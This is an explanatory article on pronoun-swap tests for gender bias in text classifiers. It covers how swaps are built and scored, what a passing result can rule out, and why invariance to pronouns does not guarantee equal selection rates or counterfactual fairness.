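# Pronoun-Swap Tests for Gender Bias in Text Classifiers: What Passing Them Shows and Does Not Show

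## What a pronoun-swap test is and what it is meant to detect

A pronoun-swap test checks a text classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, for gender bias. The tester takes a text about a person, changes "she" to "he" or the reverse, runs both versions through the classifier and compares the outputs. For example, a classifier that assigns occupations to short biographies might receive this text: "She graduated from Lehigh University with honours in 1998 and has worked for years in patient support and diabetes education." The other version begins with "He" and is otherwise identical. If the classifier gives the first version a score of 0.83 for "nurse" and the second 0.71, the pronoun alone caused the difference. If both versions scored 0.83, the classifier would pass the test for this pair.

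The scores are hypothetical. The biography adapts an example in *Bias in Bios* (2019), by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, who collected 397,340 online biographies in 28 occupations to study how occupation classifiers treat women and men. A broader version, the gender-swap test, also changes gendered nouns, titles or first names.

### Scores, thresholds and labels

A classifier usually computes a score for each category, typically a number between 0 and 1, and then applies a rule that turns the score into a label. For a yes-or-no question, the rule is a threshold, and scores at or above it become "yes". With a threshold of 0.5, both versions of the biography are labeled "nurse", so a tester who looks only at labels finds no difference. With a threshold of 0.75, the "he" version loses the label. When there are several categories to choose from, the program normally picks the one with the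 highest score.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all sold sentiment classifiers, which rate text as positive, negative or neutral. Other classifiers flag toxic comments, and some help recruiters work out from a CV or online profile what a person does and which job might suit them. When a classifier is used for triage, its score determines whose case comes first. *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) gives the example of a customer-support system that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's.

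Until recently, developers mostly built such tools by fine-tuning, which means further training a general language model of modest size, such as BERT, on examples that people had labelled. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, describe a shift towards prompting, in which the user describes the task to a large language model and asks for a label. In their comparison, the prompted models often matched or beat the fine-tuned ones. However, the earlier comparisons reviewed in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) favour fine-tuned models on stability and computing cost.

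The newest tools return a probability for every option without any training by the user. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the purpose-built predictors from 24 research papers with one of these tools. It did as well or better on 12 of 46 test sets, including five of the six with only two labels, at a median cost of five cents per thousand texts. Fine-tuning remained the most accurate option overall. A pronoun-swap test works the same way on all these systems, since it needs only their outputs. But a person who sets up a classifier by writing one question has no training set of their own to inspect for gender imbalance, so they have to rely more on testing the outputs.

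### Two routes from gender to a score

Gender can influence a score through explicit gender markers, such as "she", "father" and "Mr", or through proxies, which are features that correlate with gender without stating it. Some proxies are obvious, such as a women's college on a CV. Style of description is a less obvious proxy that economists have measured.

Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, analysed the closing paragraphs of almost 9,000 reference letters for about 2,900 economists seeking academic jobs. They sorted the letters by whether the vocabulary stressed natural talent ("ability") or hard work ("grindstone"). Women were about 3.5 percentage points less likely than men to get an ability letter, and 2.3 to 2.8 points more likely to get a grindstone letter. The differences are modest (about a quarter of all the letters were ability letters),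 and no reader could tell a candidate's gender from one letter's type. Still, a classifier that scores "brilliant" above "hard-working" would lower women's scores on average, and a pronoun swap would not reveal this because it leaves both words unchanged.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compare deleting names, pronouns and titles from a biography to holding an orchestra audition behind a curtain. The sound of a candidate's shoes can still give away their gender, so many orchestras also roll out a carpet or have candidates take their shoes off. Similarly, the rest of a biography can still reveal gender after those words are deleted. A pronoun-swap test measures how much a classifier's output depends on some of these words, but not how much it depends on gender clues in the rest of the text.

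### Invariance tests and their ancestry

A pronoun-swap test is a kind of invariance test. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the CheckList testing toolkit, defines an invariance test as one in which the tester changes the input in a way that should preserve the correct label and expects the prediction to stay the same. One of the paper's tests replaces the place name in a tweet to an airline, because a complaint about a flight to Cuba is still a complaint if the flight went to Canada. A pronoun-swap test therefore assumes that changing the pronoun does not change the correct label. This is safe to assume when a classifier predicts whether someone is a nurse, but it would be wrong for a program that routes patients' messages to a prostate clinic, where a change in output would not be a fault.

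Ribeiro and colleagues took the idea from metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique that Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose answers are hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. A faulty version reports that the shortest path from c to a has length 34. In a large network, no tester could verify that by hand. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest path from a to c must have the same length, so the tester runs the reversed query and compares the results. If the lengths differ, the program has a bug, even though the tester never learns the correct length.

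The method is attractive for fairness testing because a tester can require two versions of a CV to get the same score, even though often nobody knows what score the CV deserves. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) lists changes to names, pronouns and gendered nouns among the standard ways of applying the method, and *BiasFinder* (2021) states this requirement formally for sentiment classifiers. *GenFair* (2025) applies the method to large language models, with prompts such as a request to assess a loan application from a man and then the same request for a woman.

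When there is no right answer to check against, agreement between two outputs is only weak evidence that they are correct, because both may be wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) measures this for language tasks in general. The model's answer to the original input was wrong in about 37% of the groups of related inputs. That 37% consists of about 10% where the comparison flagged a problem and 27% where the outputs satisfied the rule and the error went unnoticed, so the comparison missed nearly three quarters of the wrong answers. A gender-swap test has the same limitation. A classifier that scores a well-qualified nurse at 0.2 under either pronoun passes, even though both scores are too low.

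Pronoun-swap tests also derive from audit studies of employers, in which researchers send fictitious job applications to real vacancies, randomly assign characteristics such as gender, and count which applications get a response. *Gender composition predicts gender bias* (Galos and Coppock, 2023) identifies what appears to be the first such study of gender, conducted in Victoria, Australia, in 1986. The researchers sent 1,982 résumés to 991 openings and found that women's applications were 2.4 percentage points less likely to lead to an interview invitation. Classifiers are easier to test than employers, who would grow suspicious if they received the same résumé under two names. A tester can give a classifier thousands of pairs of texts that differ only in the pronoun.

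The audit studies also show that an average can hide opposite effects in different occupations. Galos and Coppock reanalysed 57 of them and found that the mean effect of being a woman was slightly positive, at 1.2 percentage points, but women did worse in occupations that men dominate and better in those that women dominate. In the United States, Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, pooled 37 studies with 243,202 applications and found no statistically significant gender gap overall, but again a pattern that followed the gender make-up of the occupation. In a classifier, "she" could likewise raise the score for nurse and lower it for surgeon, and a tester who averaged over occupations would see almost no effect.

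### Comparing groups of people

Audit studies and pronoun swaps both hold the application fixed. Another approach leaves the texts unedited and compares how actual women and men fare. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, call measures of this kind "statistical" and measures that come from editing the gender in a text "causal".

Two statistical measures matter most here. The selection-rate gap is the difference between women and men in how often the classifier gives the favourable output:

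P(selected | woman) − P(selected | man)

The true-positive-rate gap makes the same comparison, but only among people who really belong to the class in question:

P(selected | woman, qualified) − P(selected | man, qualified)

Suppose a classifier screens the CVs of 100 women and 100 men, and suppose that somebody has established independently who is qualified.

| Invented counts | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
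| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 40 | 50 |
| Applicants selected | 30 | 45 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 24 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 30 / 100 = 30% | 45 / 100 = 45% |
| True-positive rate | 24 / 40 = 60% | 40 / 50 = 80% |

The selection-rate gap is 30 − 45 = −15 percentage points and the true-positive-rate gap is 60 − 80 = −20 points, where a minus sign means that women fare worse. A classifier can have one gap without the other. If this one had selected 32 of the 40 qualified women and the same six unqualified ones, the true-positive rates would be equal at 80%, but the selection rates would still be 38% for women and 45% for men. Whether that remaining difference is unfair depends on why fewer of the women counted as qualified and whether the judgment of who is qualified was sound. Using the true-positive-rate gap means accepting that judgment, while a pronoun-swap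 test does not require it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues chose the true-positive-rate gap because it can worsen an existing imbalance. In the table, women make up 40 of the 90 qualified applicants (44%) but 24 of the 64 qualified applicants whom the classifier selects (37.5%). Whenever the gender already in the minority also has the lower true-positive rate, its share shrinks in this way, and an employer who relied on the classifier would end up with a less balanced pool than the one that applied.

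### One text in two versions, or two groups of people

A pronoun-swap test could not have produced any figure in that table. The test compares a text with an edited copy, whereas the gaps in the table compare different people, whose texts also differ. The value of a pass therefore depends on whether a classifier that treats two versions of one text alike also treats women and men alike, which the test does not establish.

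An experiment on human readers separates the two. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, gave a language model otherwise identical résumés under men's and women's names and had it write a reference letter for each. The letters differed in familiar ways. One man was "a self-driven, highly capable professional", and one woman was "a diligent professional with strong communication skills". Then 296 hiring managers in science and technology fields rated how likely they were to advance each candidate and estimated the wage the candidate would earn. Some candidates had a man's name and a letter written for a man, some had that same letter with the name and pronouns switched to female, and some had a woman's name and a letter written for a woman. Comparing the first two groups is a gender-swap test on people.

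Switching the name and pronouns made only a small and statistically insignificant difference to the managers' ratings, so as a group they came close to passing. But the women with letters written for women scored lower than the men with letters written for men, by 28.6% of a standard deviation on hiring likelihood and 31.4% on wage. Qualifications cannot explain the gap, because the résumés were the same throughout. Almost all of the gap remained when Bohren and colleagues controlled for how much each letter used the language of ability, leadership, independence and standing out. A classifier that reproduced these ratings would show little or no effect of the pronoun but would still rank the women lower.

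## How the swap is made and scored

Find-and-replace is enough to turn "she" into "he", but "her" and "his" are harder to swap because each has more than one grammatical role.

| Role in the sentence | Feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("___ resigned") | she | he |
| Object ("the board thanked ___") | her | him |
| Before a noun ("___ manager") | her | his |
| Standing alone ("the idea was ___") | hers | his |
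| Reflexive ("introduced ___") | herself | himself |

*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) points out that "her" and "his" each fill two grammatical roles, but not the same two. Depending on its role, "her" has to become "him" or "his", and "his" has to become "her" or "hers". For example, "She said her manager thanked her" should become "He said his manager thanked him." A program that always turns "her" into "his" produces "He said his manager thanked his", and one that always picks "him" produces "He said him manager thanked him." If a classifier's score changes on one of these ungrammatical sentences, the tester cannot tell whether gender or bad grammar caused the change.

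### Choosing the right form

To decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his", testers usually use a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word with its grammatical role. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) describes a swap that does this but always turns "his" into "her", on the grounds that sentences needing "hers" are rare. That shortcut is probably harmless in a large training set, but in a test it would turn "The idea was his" into "The idea was her", and the tester would have to find and remove the pair.

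Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, swap pronouns without a tagger. Their program uses the neighbouring words to choose a replacement for "her". It uses "him" after a verb such as "gave" or before a word such as "tomorrow", and "his" everywhere else. It turns "I gave her the report, and her manager approved it" into "I gave him the report, and his manager approved it". Running the program again restores the original text. This round trip is an easy check for lost information, but it does not prove that the swapped text was grammatical, and Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can fail on rare constructions.

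The program must make all the replacements in a single pass, because changing every "man" to "woman" and then every "woman" to "man" leaves only "man" in the text. It must also match whole words, or "manor" becomes "womanor", an example from Draelos (2026), who gender-swaps entire novels in *Matriarchy Classics*. Draelos swaps "Miss" only when it is capitalized, to avoid sentences like "I mister you terribly". Demir and colleagues leave quotations, computer code and email addresses unchanged.

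### Several people, and names left behind

Real texts often mention more than one person. Suppose a biography reads: "She took over the practice from her father, and he still sees patients on Fridays." Swapping every gendered word gives "He took over the practice from his mother, and she still sees patients on Fridays." Two people have changed gender, so a change in the score might come from either. If the tester swaps only the words about the subject, the result is "He took over the practice from his father, and he still sees patients on Fridays", which no longer makes clear who sees the patients. Swapping the words for only one person also requires coreference resolution (working out which words refer to whom). Demir and colleagues swap every gendered word and list this among the limitations of their method.

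Names cause a similar problem. After a pronoun-only swap, a text may read "Mary joined the firm in 2015. He now leads its tax team." A classifier could respond to the mismatch, or treat the passage as being about two people. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), an early paper on generating swapped training text, leaves gendered words unchanged when they refer to a person named in the text. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, object that a sentence about Tom, "a successful and powerful executive", then stays male in the swapped copy. This can strengthen the stereotype when the copy is used for training. It also makes the pair useless as a test, because the two versions are identical and a deterministic classifier is bound to pass. A tester who uses this rule needs to remove the unchanged pairs before counting passes.

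Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swap names. Using US birth records, they paired 2,500 women's names with 2,500 men's names, matching on how common each name is and how strongly it is associated with one gender. Matching on frequency alone might pair Taylor, which both women and men use, with John, while matching on gender alone might pair James with the much rarer Sybil. Because Rose, Amber and Mark are also ordinary words, the program has to detect when they are used as names.

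In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) reuse the names already in each passage. They took passages from novels that contain exactly two men's and two women's names, swapped the gendered words, and exchanged the men's names with the women's. They also made a control version in which the two men traded names with each other, as did the two women, so no one changed gender. If a system's answers change as often on the control as on the gender swap, the name changes explain the result. Xie and colleagues were testing coreference systems, but the same control works for a classifier.

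### Asking a chatbot to make the swap

A large language model can in principle handle names and coreference without special rules. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to swap the patient's gender in medical cases, giving it detailed instructions and worked examples.

Draelos's paper gives reason not to rely on a chatbot to make the swap. In July 2026, Draelos gave ChatGPT the opening of *The Great Gatsby* and told it to swap only the gendered words. One sentence mentions the narrator's male dog and a Finnish woman who makes the narrator's bed and cooks his breakfast. ChatGPT changed the dog's gender but not the woman's. In other trials, chatbots changed characters' names inconsistently or missed gendered items of clothing.

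Draelos blames the first failure on a stereotype about who cooks breakfast. One sentence is not enough evidence for that, and the paper gives no error rate for chatbots. If the explanation is right, though, such errors would remove the pairs that matter most in a bias test, such as those with a man in a job that people associate with women. Demir and colleagues chose fixed rules partly because a language model might introduce demographic changes of its own.

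Fixed rules also produce errors, though these are easier to anticipate. Draelos's own method uses a language model only to choose between the permitted pronouns and uses rules for everything else, so it cannot alter a word that is not on its list. Even so, about 42 of the 3,407 sentences in *Gatsby* (1.2%) needed correction or a manual edit. In one, "Daisy put her arm through his abruptly" had become "David put his arm through her abruptly". Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, used a dictionary of gendered words, checked the resulting texts by hand and judged 96% of them correct. In a pronoun-swap test, the other 4% could by themselves produce a flip rate of 2%. The tester therefore has to read a sample of pairs whichever method produced them.

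### Four ways to edit the same text

Testers also have to decide how much of the text to change. The four edits below all start from this invented biography: "Mary Jones is a nurse and a mother of two. She trained in Leeds."

| Edit | Result | Possible causes of a change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns only | Mary Jones is a nurse and a mother of two. He trained in Leeds. | The pronoun, or its clash with "Mary" and "mother" |
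| All explicit markers, with a matching name | Mark Jones is a nurse and a father of two. He trained in Leeds. | Stated gender, or other associations of the new name |
| Name only | Mark Jones is a nurse and a mother of two. She trained in Leeds. | The name, or its clash with "mother" and "she" |
| Markers removed | The candidate is a nurse and a parent of two. They trained in Leeds. | The missing gender information, or the new wording |

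The pronoun-only edit is the most precise, but it suits only texts without a first name or gendered nouns. Changing the name alone suits a CV, which seldom contains pronouns. For a biography like this one, only the second edit leaves a coherent text.

Names carry information about ethnicity and age as well as gender. In *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of language models that rate how urgently emergency patients need care, Young and Matthews (2026) therefore drew each replacement name from a pool for the same race. They also tested the parts of the swap separately on two models. One edit changed "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male". Another changed Keisha to Aaliyah, also a Black woman's name, to see how much any change of name affects the rating. One of the two models showed a bias against women only when name and gender changed together.

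Removing the markers instead tests whether stated gender matters at all. To find out which gender gains or loses, the tester has to compare the neutral text with both a female and a male version. Removal also tends to change more of the wording. In Gourabathina and colleagues' instructions, "He is" becomes "They are", so the verb changes as well. It can also easily remove too much. One of Young and Matthews's edits deleted the whole line that identified the patient, including age, which is medically relevant. They had to run another version that kept the age before they could interpret the result.

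### Pairs to throw out

Some texts become unusable after a swap. Draelos's gender-swapped *Gatsby* contains the line "The next April David had his little boy", which works in a novel but not in a medical record. Xie and colleagues reject a swapped text if it contradicts common knowledge, as when a historical person changes gender, or if the swap alters its meaning so that the correct label changes or can no longer be determined.

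To enforce these rules, Xie and colleagues took passages mainly from fiction, where real people seldom appear, and asked annotators to flag anything that contradicted common sense. Three annotators also labelled each version independently, and the researchers discarded any set of four versions that did not all have the same majority label. After they also removed passages about real people and balanced the number of male and female originals, 1,002 sets remained from 2,585 passages. Because the passages come mainly from fiction, a classifier may behave differently on CVs.

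Medical audits need stricter rules because sex often matters to the diagnosis. Young and Matthews excluded obstetric cases from the hospital records, then left another 22 of their 9,368 patient descriptions unpaired because the complaint concerned pregnancy, the prostate, the testicles, the ovaries or the cervix. Gourabathina and colleagues used a much broader keyword filter, with six groups of terms that include "pregnant" and "prostate" but also "thyroid", "breast cancer" and "period". Men get thyroid disease and, occasionally, breast cancer, and a simple keyword search for "period" would also catch "a period of six weeks". Of the 100 cancer cases in their collection, only 59 have a gender-swapped version.

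Neither a narrow nor a broad filter is plainly better, because a narrow one may let through pairs in which a different answer is medically justified, while a broad one shrinks the range of cases that a pass covers. As a useful second check, Gourabathina and colleagues repeat part of their analysis using only cases in which the majority recommendation of a panel of physicians stayed the same after the edit. They concede that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not make two texts medically equivalent.

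The problem also arises outside medicine. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of chatbot prompts that differ in gender or race, and used a language model to classify whether the answers should match. The model classified only 1,737 pairs, about two-thirds, as needing matching answers. In 379 pairs, the correct answer depended on the difference, as with a request for notable women film-makers, and in the other 466, matching and differing answers were both reasonable. A classifier with a narrow task, such as identifying an occupation, will usually have fewer exceptions. Testers should still decide which pairs to exclude before they see any outputs, or they may be tempted to explain away failures.

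### Turning pairs into scores

Suppose that n valid pairs remain. For pair i, let fᵢ be the classifier's score for the female version and mᵢ its score for the male version. Three common measures are:

Flip rate = (number of pairs in which the predicted class changes) / n

Signed gap = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − mᵢ)

Mean absolute gap = (1/n) Σ |fᵢ − mᵢ|

A positive signed gap means that the female versions score higher on average. If four pairs have differences of +0.10, −0.10, +0.05 and −0.05, the differences cancel and the signed gap is 0. The mean absolute gap, which ignores the signs, is 0.075. The classifier reacts to gender in every pair, but the signed gap does not show it. When the direction depends on the occupation, calculating a separate signed gap for each occupation shows the pattern.

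Xie and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a coreference system built on the language model BERT-large. The system was right 72.6% of the time on male versions and 72.1% on female ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But within the sets, its answers switched between right and wrong significantly more often when the genders changed than when people of the same gender traded names.

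The flip rate misses any change in the predicted probability that doesn't change the label. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probability that falls from 0.95 to 0.85. At a threshold of 0.5 the label stays the same, but the drop could still move an applicant down a ranked list.

A fourth measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the probabilities of all the classes at once. Let P be the probabilities for one version of the text, Q those for the other, and M the average of the two. Then:

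JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M) = Σₖ P(k) log₂ [P(k) / M(k)]

Here k runs over the classes, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between 0, when the probabilities are identical, and 1, when the two versions have no possible class in common. The tester computes it for each pair and averages the results. These invented cases show how it differs from the simpler measures:

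| Change from male to female version | Label flips? | Change in nurse score | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 0.95 → 0.85, not nurse 0.05 → 0.15 | No | −0.10 | 0.021 |
| Nurse 0.55 → 0.45, not nurse 0.45 → 0.55 | Yes | −0.10 | 0.007 |
| Nurse 0.60 → 0.60, physician 0.30 → 0.10, dietitian 0.10 → 0.30 | No | 0 | 0.075 |

The only case that flips has the smallest divergence. In the last row, the pronoun moves a fifth of the total probability from physician to dietitian, but neither the flip rate nor the nurse score reflects this shift. The divergence does not show which gender benefits, so it works best alongside a signed gap for each class. It also requires class probabilities, which some commercial language models do not supply.

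When a system returns only labels, the tester can still count the flips in each direction. Young and Matthews divide the number of flips that disadvantage the woman by the number that disadvantage the man. If 12 pairs flip, 8 against the woman and 4 against the man, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the two counts are equal, however many pairs flip.

Language models can give different answers to the same text, even at settings meant to prevent this, so some changes after a swap have nothing to do with gender. When Young and Matthews ran 500 identical cases through one model twice, 0.4% of the ratings changed. The flip rate, the mean absolute gap and the divergence all include this noise in the measured effect of the swap. This is one reason to compare them with a paraphrase baseline, which is the amount of change that harmless rewording causes.

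### What zero flips can rule out

A classifier that has no flips in the test could still have a true flip rate (the rate over all texts of the same kind) above zero, because the sample may have missed the texts that flip. If the true rate is p and the pairs are independent, the probability of seeing no flips in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so we can be 95% confident that the true flip rate is below about that value.

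| Pairs tested, with no flips | Upper bound on the true flip rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

If swapping the pronouns changes none of a classifier's decisions on 300 pairs, the test rules out only flip rates above about 1%. If an employer screened 100,000 applications using a classifier with a true flip rate just under 1%, nearly 1,000 applicants could get a different decision because of a pronoun.

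The bound also assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose a tester makes the 300 pairs by putting 30 job titles into each of ten sentences, and the sentence largely determines whether the label flips. The effective sample size is then closer to ten than 300, and ten pairs without a flip only rule out flip rates above about 26%. The bound also applies only to the kind of text tested, so 300 short biographies of nurses provide little evidence about surgeons' CVs, or about any text that the tester excluded because the swap would not work.

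## What follows logically from passing

Suppose a tester swapped the pronouns in every text a classifier will ever receive, and no output changed. This test would have no sampling error, but the classifier could still select women and men at very different rates.

### Why a gap can survive a perfect pass

Split each text into its pronouns, p, and everything else, r. Let f(p, r) be 1 if the classifier selects the text and 0 if it does not. Perfect invariance means that f(she, r) = f(he, r) for every r. The pronoun then makes no difference, so we can write the output simply as f(r). The selection rate for women is:

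P(selected | woman) = Σᵣ f(r) P(r | woman)

Here P(r | woman) is the probability that a woman's text, without its pronouns, reads r. The formula for men is the same with P(r | man), and subtracting it gives:

Selection-rate gap = Σᵣ f(r) [P(r | woman) − P(r | man)]

The formula no longer includes the pronoun, but it still depends on gender because women's and men's texts may differ in other ways. The gap must be zero if the two sets of texts are alike apart from the pronouns, or if the classifier gives every text the same result. Otherwise, it is zero only when the differences happen to cancel out. The same formula gives the true-positive-rate gap when its probabilities are calculated only for qualified women and qualified men.

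Take a classifier that screens reference letters and accepts every letter containing the word "led". Suppose that 60% of men's letters and 40% of women's contain it. Only two kinds of r matter here, those with "led" and those without, so the gap is:

1 × (0.40 − 0.60) + 0 × (0.60 − 0.40) = −0.20

Swapping the pronouns neither adds nor removes "led", so the flip rate and the signed gap are both zero. Yet the classifier selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple occupation classifier after setting the weights of its gendered words to zero.

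This alone does not show that the classifier is unfair. If the men really had led more teams and the job requires that experience, an employer could defend the rule. But if referees wrote "led" about men and "helped to run" about women who had done the same work, the rule would penalise women for the referees' choice of words. A pronoun-swap test gives the same result in both cases.

The size of the possible gap depends on how much the rest of the text, r, reveals about gender, because any invariant classifier with a gap can be used to guess gender. If there are equal numbers of women's and men's letters and the classifier accepts men's letters 20 percentage points more often, guessing "man" for each accepted letter and "woman" for each rejected one is right 60% of the time. In general, a gap of g allows guesses that are right with probability (1 + g)/2, so if nobody could guess gender from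 r with an accuracy above a, the gap cannot exceed 2a − 1. A maximum accuracy of 50%, which is chance, rules out any gap, while a maximum of 80% allows a gap of up to 60 percentage points.

A tester can therefore train a program to guess gender from texts without pronouns. If the program succeeds, a large gap is possible, though the classifier may not have one. If it fails, a large gap may still be possible, because a better program might have succeeded.

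### Equal rates from a classifier that reads the pronoun

Now suppose the developer notices the gap and adds a rule. The new classifier still accepts every letter that contains "led". It also accepts a letter without "led" if the letter uses "she" and mentions a project-management certificate, as a third of such letters do.

| Per 100 letters of each kind | Women's | Men's |
|---|---|---|
| Letters that contain "led" | 40 | 60 |
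| Letters with "she" and the certificate but no "led" | 20 | 0 |
| Letters that the original classifier accepts | 40 | 60 |
| Letters that the new classifier accepts | 60 | 60 |

The selection rates are now equal at 60%. But the classifier rejects all 20 extra letters if a tester changes "she" to "he", so swaps flip the decision on 20% of the women's letters. They also flip the decision on some men's letters. If a third of the 40 men's letters without "led" mention the certificate, the classifier would accept about 13 of them after a change from "he" to "she".

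A more general formula covers both classifiers. Assuming that women's texts use "she" and men's use "he", the selection-rate gap is the sum of a pronoun effect and a text effect:

Pronoun effect = Σᵣ [f(she, r) − f(he, r)] P(r | woman)

Text effect = Σᵣ f(he, r) [P(r | woman) − P(r | man)]

The pronoun effect is the signed gap in labels that a tester would find by swapping the pronouns in women's texts. The text effect is −20 points for both classifiers. The pronoun effect is zero for the original classifier and +20 points for the new one, where it offsets the text effect. A pronoun-swap test measures only the pronoun effect, and a comparison of selection rates measures only the sum of the two effects.

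Invariance and equal selection rates do not imply each other, but a classifier can have both. For example, a classifier that accepts every letter mentioning a licence would have both if half of the women's letters and half of the men's mentioned one.

### Counterfactual fairness

A pronoun-swap test is often described as a test of counterfactual fairness, but the original definition demands much more. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. To make this precise they need a causal model, which is a set of equations for what influences what. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other observed features, U the background factors that nothing else in the model causes, and Ŷ the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if:

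P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible output y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The subscript A←a′ means that we set the attribute to a′ and let the consequences follow. Calculating the right-hand side takes three steps:

1. Use what we know about the person to infer the background factors U.
2. Set the attribute to its other value.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on the attribute, including the features in X, and then the prediction.

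"Counterfactual Fairness" (Kusner et al., 2017) includes an example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simple version, each driver's preference for red cars is a score X = A + U, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. If the price rises with X alone, members of the group pay more for the same driving. If it depends only on X − A, which equals U, changing a driver's group would not change the price.

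The insurer who ignores race is therefore unfair in this example, and the one who uses it to correct the car score is fair. Kusner and colleagues use this example to argue against "fairness through unawareness", the idea that an algorithm is fair if it does not use the protected attribute. They also prove that a prediction meets their definition if it depends only on factors that the attribute does not influence.

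For a reference letter, the third step would mean rewriting the letter. Had the candidate been a man, the referee might have written "led" instead of "helped to run", and the candidate might have had different jobs. A pronoun swap skips this step. It changes p and holds r fixed, so it captures the direct effect of the pronoun but not the effect of gender on the rest of the text. If gender causes fewer women's letters to contain "led", the original "led" classifier violates counterfactual fairness even though it passes every swap.

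Researchers on causation draw the same distinction in a well-known case from the 1970s, when the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of men who applied for graduate study and 35% of women. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) explain how a causal analyst would isolate the direct effect of sex. The analyst compares the admission rates a department would have if all its applicants reported their sex as male and if they all reported it as female. A pronoun swap makes the same kind of change to a text. Whether the indirect effect through choice of department is also unfair is a separate judgment, and Kusner and colleagues mention variants of their definition that allow some causal routes and forbid others.

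### The version for words

For text, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, proposed a narrower standard, counterfactual token fairness. (A token is a word or part of a word.) It starts from a list of identity terms and requires that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every text x′ made by exchanging one listed term for another. Here f is the classifier's score and ε is the largest difference that the tester will tolerate. Their motivating example is a classifier of toxic comments that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability. No causal model of anyone's life is necessary to see that something is wrong there.

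The definition of passing depends heavily on the list of terms to be swapped. Garg and colleagues trained a version of their classifier that replaced each listed term with the same placeholder, which brought the gap for those terms to exactly zero. For terms left off the list, the average gap was 0.090, compared with 0.091 for the ordinary classifier. A classifier that ignores "she" and "he" could still react to "Ms" or "chairwoman". Some comparisons also need more than one change. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where swapping only one word would produce a sentence few people would write.

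Another approach edits the numbers a language model computes from a text, rather than the text itself. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) splits these numbers into a part that carries information about an attribute such as gender and a neutral part from which no linear formula can predict that attribute. The method keeps the neutral part and replaces the other with the value expected for a similar text about someone from the other group. This could capture gender clues spread across a whole letter, including its style.

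The method finds only information that a linear formula can detect, and it requires access to the model's internal numbers. It also relies on correlation, so if letters about women mention nursing more often, the edit may change the information about nursing too, whether or not the tester considers nursing part of gender.

### When individual and group standards coincide

Counterfactual fairness is hard to check directly because nobody can observe the letter a referee would have written had the candidate been a man. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) show that whether selection rates, which are easy to observe, can stand in for it depends on how bias entered the data. They analyse three situations, illustrated here with invented examples from hiring.

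| How bias entered the data | Example | Counterfactual fairness then amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Managers fail to record some of women's good work | Equal selection rates |
| Selection on the label | Women who do badly leave the records more often than men who do badly | Equal true-positive and false-positive rates |
| Selection on predictors | The firm has results only for people it hired, and it hired women only with stronger CVs | Calibration |

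Calibration means that a given output is equally reliable for both groups. For example, if 70% of the men the classifier selects are qualified, then 70% of the women it selects are too.

The measurement-error case applies to the letters. If gender affects which successes managers record but not who succeeds, a counterfactually fair classifier must select women and men at equal rates. The "led" classifier does not, so it is not counterfactually fair. The tester can tell this from the selection rates, without imagining rewritten letters.

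Anthis and Veitch checked the theory on income data to which they had added a simulated protected attribute. With measurement error, their counterfactually fair predictor's selection rates for the two groups differed by only 0.0005. But it missed equalized odds, which requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates, by 0.09 and calibration by 0.82, so it would have looked biased if judged by either of those measures.

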